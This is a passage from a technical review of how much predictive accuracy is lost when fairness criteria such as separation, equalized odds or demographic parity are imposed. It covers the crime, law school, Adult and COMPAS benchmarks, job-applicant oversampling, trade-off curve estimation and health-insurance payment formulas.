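Here r is the correlation between the attribute and the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between the attribute and the prediction after a linear adjustment for the outcome. The UCI documentation lists correlations of 0.63, −0.68 and 0.04 between the violent crime rate and the percentages of Black, white and Asian residents. These give expected scores of 0.24, 0.34 and less than 0.001, while Xi and Yu report 0.201, 0.274 and 0.002. The reported scores follow the same pattern and fall sharply after reweighting, so the code almost certainly uses the correct baseline and the mistake is only in the printed equation.

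The sign of Xi and Yu's measure does not reveal which group the model disadvantages, although they write that it does. Mutual information does not indicate the direction of a disparity, and every value in their table is positive. An analyst would have to look at the predictions to learn which communities receive higher ones.

The scores for a yes-or-no attribute have a different weakness, which is that they can depend on the classifier used to estimate them. Almajed and colleagues ranked models by their density ratio for separation, first using ordinary logistic regression and then a version with a Gaussian kernel. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89 on the law school data but only 0.12 on the crime data. In 40 simulated datasets, the rankings disagreed more as the gap between the groups grew, partly because the classifiers produced probabilities extremely close to 1. The density ratios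 for the crime data are therefore less reliable than those for the law school data, although the mutual information scores also improved in both.

### Testing the Gaussian formula

The UCI correlations also allow a test of the formula for the accuracy cost in Gaussian data. For the percentage of Black residents, r² is 0.397 and the uncorrected R² is 0.632, so the best R² under separation is

R²(sep) = (0.632 − 0.397) / (1 − 0.794 + 0.251) = 0.514

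The formula predicts a loss of 0.118 in R². Xi and Yu's reweighted models had R² values of 0.532 and 0.538, which are losses of 0.100 and 0.094. These are close to the prediction, and they should be somewhat smaller because reweighting did not remove the whole violation.

However, about a quarter of the excess covariance remained, even though the score fell by about 95%. The score understates small violations because it depends on the square of the correlation between the attribute and the prediction at a given outcome. A partial correction loses much less accuracy than a full one, and at this level of violation the best linear predictor would have an R² of about 0.565. Reweighting's R² was about 0.03 lower. The formula's prediction came close partly because two errors offset each other. The correction was incomplete, which saved accuracy, and inefficient, which lost some.

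The same calculation works for Xi and Yu's other tests. For the yes-or-no attributes, the correlation in the table is the one implied by the uncorrected model's violation score. For the law school data, the R² of the reweighted models is calculated from their MSE. The last row applies the formula only to the percentage of white residents, so the best possible R² with all three percentages may be even lower.

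| Data and attribute | r | Uncorrected R² | Best R² with no violation | Best R² with the remaining violation | R² with FairReweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, race | 0.24 | 0.526 | 0.512 | 0.523 | 0.520, 0.487 |
| Crime, mainly white or not | 0.48 | 0.626 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.562, 0.567 |
| Crime, percentage Black | 0.63 | 0.632 | 0.514 | 0.563, 0.567 | 0.532, 0.538 |
| Crime, three percentages | −0.68 | 0.635 | 0.468 | 0.577, 0.550 | 0.529, 0.493 |

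*Where a cell has two values, the first is for the neighbours method and the second is for the kernel method.*

The formula explains why reweighting reduced accuracy so little on the law school data and so much on the crime data. The uncorrected models are about equally accurate, but race is weakly correlated with first-year grades and strongly correlated with crime rates. The predicted loss from full separation rises from 0.014 in the first row to 0.047, 0.118 and 0.167 in the others. With the neighbours method, the actual losses rise in the same order, from about 0.006 to 0.064, 0.100 and 0.106. An analyst could have used the formula to predict that correcting the crime data would reduce accuracy much more than correcting the law school data.

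The formula is less reliable for predicting the exact loss. For the yes-or-no crime attribute, reweighting lost more accuracy than the formula predicts for full separation, even though some of the violation remained. Part of the difference may come from the implied correlation. The violation scores for the percentages were about 15% to 20% lower than expected. If the same is true here, the correlation is closer to 0.51 and the predicted loss is 0.057, though that is still the loss for full separation.

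Small samples are a likely reason for the extra loss on the crime data. Xi and Yu trained each model on 997 communities and list 119 features. By a standard approximation, estimating that many coefficients from so few cases raises the expected test error of a linear regression by about 14%. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, and if they reduced it to 700, the increase would be about 20%. The difference would account for most of the additional 0.03 lost when correcting for the percentage of Black residents.

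A reduction of this size is plausible, since a correlation of 0.4 is enough to cause it in Gaussian data. Communities with an unusual combination of racial make-up and crime rate could receive very large weights. Training on all 1,994 communities instead of half should reduce this part of the loss of accuracy.

On the law school data, the kernel method lost about 0.036 more than necessary, by the MSE figures. Sample size does not explain this, because each model had about 11,000 students and only ten features, so even a large reduction in the effective sample should hardly matter. One possible cause is a poor density estimate, which would be consistent with Xi and Yu's warning that such errors can be hard to detect.

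The crime data are far from Gaussian. The average rescaled crime rate is 0.24 but the median is 0.15, and the dataset's creators set every value more than three standard deviations above the average to 1. The comparison above is still valid, because the formula gives the best linear predictor that meets the covariance constraint for any data, and Xi and Yu's numeric score measures violations of that same constraint. But in skewed data a score of zero would not guarantee separation, and removing the remaining violation of separation might reduce accuracy further.

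### Berk and colleagues' price of fairness

Long before FairReweighing, Berk and colleagues asked whether the accuracy cost follows a common pattern across datasets. They defined the price of fairness as the lowest MSE a model can reach when its fairness penalty is at most a share α of the original penalty, divided by the MSE of the unconstrained model:

PoF(α) = lowest MSE with penalty ≤ α × original penalty / unconstrained MSE

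On the crime data, FairReweighing's increase in MSE ranges from about 16% for the yes-or-no attribute to 39% for the three percentages with the kernel method. These figures are calculated from R² because the MSE values are coarsely rounded.

Berk and colleagues tested two main penalties. Both compare predictions for pairs of people from different groups and give more weight to pairs with similar outcomes. The individual penalty squares the difference in each pair's predictions before averaging, so the differences cannot cancel out. The group penalty averages the differences before squaring, so a prediction that is too high for one person can offset one that is too low for someone else in the same group.

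Neither penalty measures exactly how much accuracy a model loses by satisfying separation. A model can satisfy separation and still have a large individual penalty, because random errors make its predictions differ for people with the same outcome. The group penalty can be zero even when separation is violated, because violations in opposite directions can cancel out.

The experiments applied the penalties to six datasets on income, crime rates, reoffending, credit card default, the bar exam and prison sentences, using linear regression for numerical outcomes and logistic regression for the rest. The loss of accuracy varied widely. Tightening the constraint reduced accuracy only slightly for reoffending and prison sentences, but the loss grew steadily for crime rates and the bar exam. With the individual penalty, the models for reoffending and credit card default could be made somewhat fairer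 with almost no loss of accuracy, until accuracy began to fall sharply. In the other four datasets, accuracy fell at a roughly constant rate.

Berk and colleagues also compared a single model for everyone with a separate model for each group. In most cases separate models barely improved the trade-off, although in theory they should. Separate models considerably reduced the price of group fairness for the bar exam, but they increased the price of individual fairness for income. Berk and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to overfitting, which led cross-validation to choose a stronger general penalty on the coefficients. They conclude that the trade-off depends on the domain and lacks "prescriptive 'universals'".

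Some of this variety comes from the measure. Predicting the average for everyone reduces both penalties to zero and has an MSE equal to the variance of the outcome. The price of fairness, which is the ratio of the constrained model's MSE to the unconstrained model's, can therefore never exceed 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is that of the unconstrained model. This limit is 2.7 when R² is 0.63, but only 1.11 when R² is 0.10. A low ratio may mean that fairness requires little loss of accuracy, or that the original model had little accuracy to lose. Reporting R² before and after the correction would distinguish the two.

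The groups in the crime experiment may also be badly defined. Berk and colleagues say they grouped communities by whether the percentage of Black residents was higher than that of every other group, and they name the columns they compared, such as "blackPerCap" and "whitePerCap". According to the UCI documentation, those columns contain each group's income per person, while the percentage of Black residents is in "racepctblack". The documentation also warns that comparing values between such columns is not meaningful, because each column was rescaled separately. If Berk and colleagues used the columns they name, they chose their 227 minority communities by comparing rescaled incomes, and their crime result is weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by correcting for a community's racial make-up.

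### More recent regression studies

Regression studies from 2026 continue to use the same datasets, but they often measure demographic parity instead of separation. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) predicts law school grades, crime rates and California house prices, and holds out a fifth of each dataset for testing. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) treats ten features of a community's population as sensitive attributes at once, including its racial make-up, age structure and share of foreign-born residents. It removes these and closely related columns from the crime data, which leaves 72 predictors. It then compares methods by test MSE at different levels of disparity. One method reached the lowest disparity but lost much more accuracy. Another was competitive only for small reductions in disparity.

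These results cannot be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost under separation. On the crime data, the Gaussian formula gives an R² of 0.514 under separation with respect to the percentage of Black residents, but 0.235 under demographic parity. A method that loses a lot of accuracy when it targets parity might lose much less if it targeted separation.

Even studies of separation on the crime data are hard to compare, because researchers define the attribute differently. Xi and Yu ask whether a community is mainly white, while Steinberg and colleagues ask whether more than half of its residents are Black. Tang and Zhang use the percentage of Black residents itself in their experiments on equalized odds. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* splits the communities into groups of 1,032 and 962. Each choice gives a different correlation between the attribute and the crime rate. By the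 formula, switching from Xi and Yu's yes-or-no attribute to the percentage of Black residents raises the expected loss from 0.047 to 0.118, even with the same communities, outcome and type of model.

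## Classification benchmarks and estimated trade-off curves

Few regression studies measure separation, but the literature on yes-or-no outcomes is much larger. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications. Separation is also easier to check for yes-or-no outcomes, where it is called equalized odds, than for numerical ones.

Classification studies usually measure accuracy as the share of people the model classifies correctly, which depends on a threshold. A typical classifier estimates each person's chance of a positive outcome and predicts one if the chance is at least 50%. If a correction lowers someone's estimated chance from 90% to 55%, accuracy stays the same, although the squared error may change a lot. If it lowers the chance from 51% to 49%, the prediction changes. A loss of accuracy in a classification study therefore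 does not translate directly into a rise in MSE or a fall in R².

### FairBalance on eight datasets

Yu and colleagues compared Kamiran and Calders's weights with FairBalance, which weights the data so that positives and negatives have equal total weight within every group. They trained logistic regressions on eight datasets, splitting each at random 30 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing. One of the datasets, Adult, contains 1994 US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

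The table shows medians over the 30 splits. The gap is a version of the average odds difference that works for more than two groups. Yu and colleagues add each group's true positive rate to its false positive rate, then halve the difference between the highest and lowest totals. Adult and COMPAS each have four groups because the groups combine two sensitive attributes, sex and race.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, Kamiran and Calders | Accuracy, FairBalance | Gap, no correction | Gap, Kamiran and Calders | Gap, FairBalance |
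|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Heart disease | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Bank marketing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| German credit | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Credit card default | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Student grades, Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
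| Student grades, mathematics | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Kamiran and Calders's weights never lowered accuracy by more than 0.01. On COMPAS, they removed about three quarters of the gap with no visible loss of accuracy. FairBalance reduced the gap further on both Adult and COMPAS but lowered accuracy by 0.04 on Adult.

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in this measure, so it helps to look at true positive rates separately. On COMPAS, the largest difference between groups in this rate fell from 0.23 to 0.11 with Kamiran and Calders's weights and to 0.07 with FairBalance. On Adult, it fell only from 0.19 to 0.17 with Kamiran and Calders's weights, but to 0.08 with FairBalance.

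The lower bound from the mathematics of separation helps explain why correcting the Adult dataset need not reduce accuracy much. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 31% of the men and 11% of the women in this dataset have a high income. These figures and the overall base rate of about 25% imply that sex accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the outcome. If a model accounts for 40% of that variation, the lower bound on the loss from full separation by sex is only about 0.02 in R², although the true minimum could be higher.

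FairBalance loses more accuracy than this because it moves the thresholds away from 50%. A 50% threshold for everyone gives the highest accuracy, since people below it are more likely than not to have a low income. FairBalance's weights make a person whose chance of a high income equals their group's base rate appear to have a 50% chance. If sex were the only sensitive attribute, a well-fitted model would therefore predict a high income for men with a true chance above 31% and for women with a true chance above 11%. With Kamiran and Calders's weights, these thresholds would be about 58% and 27%.

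An analyst can partly predict this loss from the outcomes alone, because the threshold moves further when one outcome is much more common than the other. Chen and colleagues list the share of the more common outcome as 54.5% for COMPAS, where FairBalance lowered accuracy by 0.01. They list 70.0% for German credit and 75.2% for Adult, where accuracy fell by 0.04 on each, and 87.3% for bank marketing, where it fell by 0.06.

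The credit card data do not fit this pattern. About 78% of the clients did not default, yet FairBalance lowered accuracy by 0.12. The model is weak, so many clients probably have estimated chances of repayment between 50% and 78%, and moving the threshold reclassifies all of them. The gap also rose from 0.06 to 0.13. FairBalance made the average predicted probabilities almost equal across groups, as intended, but the yes-or-no decisions still differed, even on the training data.

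The original gap was probably small because the uncorrected model predicted that nearly everyone would repay. A model that predicted repayment for every client would be useless to a lender, but it would have an accuracy of about 0.78 and a gap of zero, better than FairBalance on both measures.

Yu and colleagues therefore also report AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Neither correction changed AUC by more than 0.01 on any dataset. However, AUC only measures how well a model ranks people, so it does not detect predictions that are too high for everyone. FairBalance produces this error when the outcome is rare. MSE would detect it, but Yu and colleagues do not report MSE.

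Their results also show how much a figure can depend on the random split. The heart disease data cover 297 people, which leaves about 89 for testing, so the apparent gain of 0.01 from Kamiran and Calders's weights amounts to one person. On German credit, with 1,000 people, the gap without a correction had a median of 0.29, but the middle half of the splits spanned 0.16. On Adult, accuracy barely varied between splits, so the loss of 0.01 is probably real.

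The size of the original violation was easier to predict. Across the eight datasets, uncorrected models tended to violate equalized odds more when the groups' base rates were further apart. The relationship was not exact, which Yu and colleagues attribute to differences in the models' accuracy.

### Large comparisons of methods

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest early comparison, testing 17 methods on eight prediction tasks with seven types of model and repeating each combination 50 times. They measured performance in 11 ways and disparity in four. Performance fell significantly in 53% of cases, disparity fell significantly in 46%, and both got worse in 25%. The best method outperformed the others in only 30% of cases.

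These percentages show how often performance fell, not how far. Chen and colleagues call a loss large if it is at least 0.8 times the standard deviation across repeated runs. On Adult, where each test set has about 13,600 people, chance alone gives accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so a loss of a quarter of a point can count as large. On German credit, with 300 test cases, a loss must be about 2 points to count as large. The percentages also combine very different methods and fairness criteria, so they do not estimate the accuracy lost to separation.

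Chen and colleagues also compared each method with Fairea, a deliberately crude alternative that replaces a random share of the original model's predictions with the more common outcome. Every gap in error rates shrinks in proportion to the share replaced. A worthwhile correction should lose less accuracy than Fairea for the same reduction in those gaps.

In Yu and colleagues' results for Adult, both Kamiran and Calders's weights and FairBalance lose less accuracy than random replacement would. Random replacement would have to change 43% of the predictions to cut the gap from 0.14 to 0.08, which would lower accuracy from 0.85 to about 0.81. Kamiran and Calders's weights reached the same gap with an accuracy of 0.84. To match FairBalance's gap of 0.03, random replacement would lower accuracy to about 0.77, compared with 0.81 for FairBalance.

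In a more recent benchmark, *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) trained classifiers on differentially private synthetic data. These are artificial records that resemble the original dataset, generated with enough noise that no individual's record can much affect the result. They tested eight corrections on four datasets, with three types of classifier, 12 levels of privacy and 20 random seeds. They measured accuracy and disparity on held-out records from the original datasets, three of which describe real people and one of which is simulated.

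Kamiran and Calders's weights reliably narrowed the gap in positive predictions but had less effect on the gap in true positive rates. They also lowered accuracy, though by less than the other methods that changed the training data. This pattern is closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, unlike in Ionescu and colleagues' simulations, where the features were unrelated to group. The weights' effect therefore seems to depend on the data, as the theory implies.

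Hardt and colleagues' method, which adjusts a trained model's predictions to meet equalized odds, did better, substantially reducing the gaps in true positive rates and positive predictions, often with little loss of accuracy. But Angelozzi and Arcolezi did not measure gaps in false positive rates, so their results do not show how close any method came to equalized odds.

They also combined performance and disparity into a single score, the distance from a perfectly accurate model with no disparity. For each setting, they compared the better of two post-processing methods, including Hardt and colleagues', with the best method that changed the training data. Post-processing scored better in 73% of comparisons, but its average advantage was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score weights performance and disparity equally, so an institution with different priorities might rank the methods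 differently.

The choice of disparity measure mattered more. On average across all the corrections, the gap between groups in true positive rates fell by 12 percentage points and the gap in positive predictions fell by 9, compared with uncorrected models trained on the same synthetic data. But the gap in accuracy grew by 2 points. The type of classifier also had some effect, and logistic regression gave less consistent results than the other two on Adult.

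The benefit of a correction varies as much as its cost. Yang and colleagues tested IFFair, which reweights individual examples, on seven datasets with four measures of disparity. With logistic regression, the version that sets a separate weight for each example more than halved the disparity in 19 of the 28 combinations of dataset and measure, and cut it by close to 90% in eight of those 19.

### Oversampling job applicants

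Most of these studies reuse the same few public datasets. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, instead used an employer's records of 2,501 applicants for service jobs in the United States. Their models predicted whether the employer had passed an applicant to the next stage, using self-report questionnaires, transcripts of recorded interviews, or both.

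The fairness criterion was the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by another's. Under the four-fifths rule, a common standard in US employment law, this ratio should be at least 0.80. The ratio does not use the true outcome, so it measures demographic parity, not separation. The employer had passed 60% of White, 46% of Black and 37% of Hispanic applicants, which gives ratios of 0.77 for Black applicants and 0.62 for Hispanic applicants.

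Hickman and colleagues repeated records of Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed, or created similar artificial ones, until the three groups had equal pass rates in the training data. Pass rates were then unrelated to group, which is also what reweighting achieves. To keep the choice of threshold from affecting the comparison, they had every model select the top half of applicants in the test data. The table shows the most accurate model for each type of input, before and after oversampling:

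| Input | Accuracy | Black/White ratio | Hispanic/White ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.602 → 0.587 | 0.627 → 0.715 | 0.674 → 0.720 |
| Interviews | 0.696 → 0.697 | 0.712 → 0.742 | 0.625 → 0.647 |
| Both | 0.706 → 0.693 | 0.715 → 0.747 | 0.611 → 0.649 |

Oversampling reduced adverse impact slightly, but every adverse impact ratio stayed below 0.80. Accuracy fell by about 0.015 in two cases and did not fall in the third. These losses are larger than they look, because always predicting rejection would give an accuracy of 0.506. The model with both inputs lost about 6% of its advantage over that baseline.

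The loss of accuracy was less predictable with a stronger correction. Hickman and colleagues added enough successful Black and Hispanic applicants to make their pass rates 1.4 times the White rate. This raised the ratio for all non-White applicants by about 0.1, with interviews alone and with both inputs. But accuracy fell by 0.006 with interviews alone and by 0.027 with both inputs, though the applicants and the correction were the same.

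These ratios do not measure separation, but we can calculate what they would be under separation. By the formula given earlier, equalized odds would make the gap in selection rates about 0.41 times the gap in base rates for the model with both inputs. The ratios would then be about 0.89 for Black applicants and 0.83 for Hispanic applicants. Oversampling moved each ratio less than a fifth of the way to these values.

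One likely reason is that race was not among the models' inputs. Hickman and colleagues note that using race to score applicants is probably illegal in the United States. As in the Gaussian case, a model without group as an input cannot subtract group differences from the other features. Removing the relationship between group and outcome from the training data then only changes the weight the model gives each answer.

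The outcome may also be biased. Accuracy here means agreement with the employer's past decisions, and Hickman and colleagues had no data on how well people later did the job. If those decisions were unfair, a model that agrees with them less often could be better at identifying good employees.

### Estimating the trade-off for one dataset

These results vary so much that an average over benchmarks is a poor guide to the trade-off on a new dataset. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, instead estimate the trade-off for each dataset individually. They define a curve that gives the smallest fairness violation any model of a chosen type can achieve at each level of accuracy. The violation can be a departure from equalized odds, equal true positive rates or demographic parity.

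Taufiq and colleagues trace this curve with a single neural network, rather than training dozens of models with different penalties for unfairness. The network takes the strength of the penalty, λ, as an extra input. During training, λ varies at random, so the network learns to behave like a separate model for each value of λ. The analyst then traces the curve by changing λ, without retraining. In their experiments, this took about a fortieth of the computing time of training separate models.

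The next step is to measure accuracy and violation on separate calibration data and allow for chance. One of their methods gives accuracy a margin of

√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

where n is the number of people in the calibration data and 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the margin is 2.0 percentage points with 4,500 people and 5.5 points with 600. COMPAS has about 6,000 people, so setting aside a tenth of them would leave a margin much larger than the loss of accuracy in Yu and colleagues' results. Taufiq and colleagues also use other methods, some of which give narrower margins but are only approximately valid in small samples.

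These margins give an upper limit on the curve. Suppose a model has a measured accuracy of 80% and a violation of 5%, with margins of 2 points for accuracy and 3 points for the violation. The analyst can then be confident that some model achieves at least 78% accuracy with a violation of at most 8%. This holds even if the network is poorly trained, although the limit may then be far above the true curve.

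A lower limit is harder to obtain because a better model might exist that nobody has trained. Taufiq and colleagues train a few extra models in the ordinary way, and if any of them beats the network, they lower the limit by the largest difference. In their experiments, two extra models changed the lower limit for only two of the 12 curves. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the network's shortfall becomes negligible with enough training data. But with limited data, the lower limit is an informed guess.

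Taufiq and colleagues tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA (celebrity photographs) and Jigsaw (online comments). The trade-off curves had very different shapes. Models could come close to perfect fairness much more easily on Jigsaw than on COMPAS. The smallest achievable violation of demographic parity rose gradually with accuracy on Adult and COMPAS, but on CelebA it rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%.

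Chance can also make identical methods look different. On COMPAS, Taufiq and colleagues tested one model on two random samples and got two visibly different curves. Without confidence intervals, an analyst might have concluded that one came from a worse method.

The intervals also show when a method loses more accuracy than necessary. Across all the datasets and fairness criteria, 45% of the results from an adversarial method were worse than the upper limit, as were 35% from a post-processing method and 3% from the best of the established methods. At most 3% of any method's results were better than the lower limit, which suggests that the limits are reasonable. A large loss in a published study may therefore come from the method rather than the data.

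None of the methods in this comparison used fixed weights like Kamiran and Calders's, but an analyst could check such weights in the same way. If the reweighted model's violation is above the upper limit for its level of accuracy, another correction would probably achieve less disparity without losing more accuracy. The main difficulty is that the method needs separate data for training and calibration, so with a small dataset the intervals may be too wide to help.

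In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) derive bounds on how far a model trained on a finite sample can fall short of any point on the best possible trade-off curve. The shortfall can affect some groups more than others, so they also work out how many people to sample from each group.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the best curve for any model at all. Their method needs only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome. It relies on the fact that the most accurate classifier with a given gap in true positive rates uses a separate threshold for each group:

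threshold for group 1 = 1 / (2 − λ/p₁)

threshold for group 2 = 1 / (2 + λ/p₂)

Here group 1 has the higher true positive rate before correction, p₁ is the share of the whole population that belongs to group 1 and has a positive outcome, and p₂ is the same share for group 2. When λ is zero, both thresholds are 50%. In the earlier example of 100 people, p₁ is 0.3 and p₂ is 0.1, so a λ of 0.05 gives thresholds of about 55% for group 1 and 40% for group 2.

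The probabilities determine the expected number of errors. Someone with a 70% chance of a positive outcome adds 0.3 expected errors if the classifier predicts a positive and 0.7 if it predicts a negative. Sharma and colleagues add these up, estimate the remaining gap in the same way, and repeat the calculation for other values of λ to trace the curve.

On Adult, their estimated curve had fewer errors than every existing method at the same level of disparity except one, a method for demographic parity that, according to Sharma and colleagues, computes a different kind of lower bound. But the true probabilities for Adult are unknown, so the researchers estimated them with a logistic regression. If that model misses patterns in the data, a better one could beat the estimated limit. Their method also covers only demographic parity and equal true positive rates, so it does not yet give a curve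 for equalized odds.

All these estimates require known outcomes for a representative group of people, which many institutions lack. A lender, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show how to estimate the curve and its uncertainty from such data. Their method assumes that the recorded information explains who was selected and that every kind of applicant had some chance of selection. If the selection process is unknown, the data may be consistent with a range of curves, which Liu and colleagues derive for certain measures of loss. In some cases they can still show that an existing yes-or-no algorithm is not on the best curve, and construct another that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

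## Evidence from health payments, public programmes and lending

Few organisations have published results from using pre-processing to correct for separation in practice. The best-documented cases come from health-plan payments, public programmes and online lending, and most use a different fairness criterion or method. They are therefore weak evidence about reweighting, but they indicate how much fairness corrections reduce accuracy outside the standard benchmarks.

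### Payments to health insurers

In the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries, regulators pay health insurers more for members who are likely to need expensive care. In the US, a linear regression predicts each member's annual spending from age, sex and diagnoses, and regulators judge the formula mainly by its R². If the formula underpredicts spending for a group, insurers lose money on that group's members and have an incentive to design plans that deter them from enrolling.

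In *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, Zink and Rose (2019) tried to correct this for people with mental health or substance use disorders. They predicted 2016 spending from 2015 diagnoses, using the records of 100,000 people with private insurance. People with these disorders made up 13.8% of the sample and cost an average of $11,520 a year, compared with $5,880 for everyone else.

The fairness criterion was that the group's average predicted spending should match its average actual spending. Zink and Rose pursued it by adding constraints or penalties when fitting the regression, so they did not use pre-processing. The table shows their cross-validated results, with underpayment as a negative number:

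| Correction | R² | Average payment error, group with disorders | Average payment error, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | −$1,872 | +$293 |
| Penalty on the difference in average errors | 12.8% | −$1,208 | +$188 |
| Constraint closing 80% of the gap | 12.6% | −$411 | +$62 |
| Penalty on underpayment | 12.5% | −$232 | +$34 |
| Constraint closing the whole gap | 12.4% | −$46 | +$4 |

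The strictest constraint removed 98% of the underpayment and lowered R² by half a percentage point. That is about 4% of the formula's explanatory power, but the MSE rose by only about 0.6% because the formula already explained so little of the variation. The constraint worked largely by raising the payments for mental health diagnoses, including a 180% increase for schizophrenia.

The loss grew roughly with the square of the share of the gap closed, as it does for partial separation corrections in the Gaussian case. The constraint meant to close 80% of the gap closed 78% of it on held-out data and lowered R² by 0.3 points. That is three fifths of the full loss, in line with the square of 0.78, which is about 0.6.

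Zink and Rose's simulations follow the same pattern, but with far larger losses. In one simulation with samples of 1,000 people, closing a fifth of the gap lowered R² from 0.56 to 0.52, and closing two fifths lowered it to 0.41. Closing the whole gap gave an R² of −0.34, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. An analyst could have predicted a loss close to the actual 0.90 by multiplying the loss from closing a fifth of the gap by 25, which gives 0.95.

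Zink and Rose attribute these poor results to regressions that had the wrong form for the simulated data. The size of the gap relative to the variation in outcomes also matters. In the simulation, the regression underpredicted the group's outcomes by 43 on average, and the simulation's equations imply a standard deviation of only about 24. Health spending varies so much from person to person that an average shortfall of $1,872 is small by comparison.

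These results do not show how much accuracy would be lost under separation, because the correction aims for a larger predicted difference between groups here, while separation requires a smaller one. Before the correction, the formula predicted that people with the disorders would cost $3,475 more than everyone else. The correction raised this difference to $5,590, close to the actual difference of $5,640. Separation allows a weak model to predict only a small difference. By the covariance constraint for Gaussian data, a model with an R² of 13% should predict a difference of only about $730.

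Spending is highly skewed, so that figure is only a rough guide. But a payment formula that satisfied separation would underpay insurers by more than $4,000 for each member with one of these disorders, so separation would be a poor goal for a formula meant to cover each group's costs.

The loss also has a different source. The constraint lowers R² because the formula has to match the group's average spending without an indicator for the group. An ordinary regression that included the indicator would match that average automatically, with no loss of R² on its training data. Zink and Rose explain that regulators may not have such a variable, or may worry that basing payments on it would encourage too much or too little care.

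### Changing the spending data before fitting

In *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods*, Bergquist, Layton and colleagues (2019) used pre-processing, changing the spending figures before fitting an ordinary regression. They did this because recorded spending partly reflects how insurers have treated people. If insurers restrict cancer care so severely that patients receive only $1,000 of it, a formula fitted to those records will set the payment at $1,000 and preserve the incentive to restrict care.

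Bergquist and colleagues therefore replaced observed spending with levels closer to what a policymaker would want. They tested this on 1.5 million people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, using diagnoses from 2010 to predict spending in 2011. One application addressed underpayment for people with mental illness, and the other low spending on people in poorer neighbourhoods. The first again used how well payments match costs for each group as its criterion, and measured accuracy by R².

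For chronic illnesses, changing the data improved the fit across groups more than any other method. Constrained regression also did well. Bergquist and colleagues describe the fall in R² from either method as trivial. For comparison, the main Medicare formula at the time had an R² of only 12.5%. Adding more illness variables helped least, perhaps because Bergquist and colleagues defined the groups with a different classification from the one in the formula.

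In the neighbourhood application, adding a variable for low income made the disparity worse. Medicare was spending too little on people in these areas, so an accurate formula with that variable would pay insurers less for them. Changing the data improved the incentives, and adding the variable as well improved them further.

If the policymaker's preferred spending levels are right, a fall in R² against observed spending would overstate the real loss, as with label bias. But no test on the data can confirm that they are right, so this conclusion depends on the policymaker's judgement.

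A more recent health study also found little loss. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025) added penalties for unfairness towards several racial and ethnic groups at once. They used the method to predict which patients in a national primary care study would develop end-stage renal disease. Fairness improved substantially for several groups, with no appreciable loss of overall fit. Like Zink and Rose, they changed the fitting procedure, not the training data.

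Regulators can also offset a loss of accuracy by improving other parts of the system. McGuire, Zink and Rose, in *Simplifying and Improving the Performance of Risk Adjustment Systems*, combined constrained regression with reinsurance for very high costs and a better choice of variables. Their simpler formulas fitted at least as well as the one then used in the US individual insurance market. An institution that compares a new, fairer system only with its old one may therefore see no loss, even if the constraint itself reduces accuracy.

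A small average loss can still mean large changes for individuals, which matters more when a model sets customers' prices. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World*, studied this for the insurer AXA using benchmark data and demographic parity. On one crime dataset, the average prediction fell by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one community's prediction fell by 0.72 and another's rose by 0.13. They argue that an insurer could not change premiums this much, because customers facing steep increases would leave.

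### Programmes with a fixed number of places

Public agencies often use predictions to decide who should receive scarce help. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four such problems. They developed three with government agencies and based the fourth on public data from DonorsChoose, a charity that raises money for classroom projects.

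| Problem | Predicted outcome | Cases in the data | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 61,192 | 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Violation within a year | 4,593 | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| School dropout, El Salvador | No return the next year | 801,242 | 25% | 10,000 | Over-age students and others |
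| Classroom crowdfunding | Project not fully funded within four months | 210,310 | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that turned out to have the predicted outcome. They measured disparity by dividing one group's true positive rate by another's. A ratio of 1 means that people who need help are equally likely to receive it in both groups. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, but they argue that missed cases matter most when a programme offers help.

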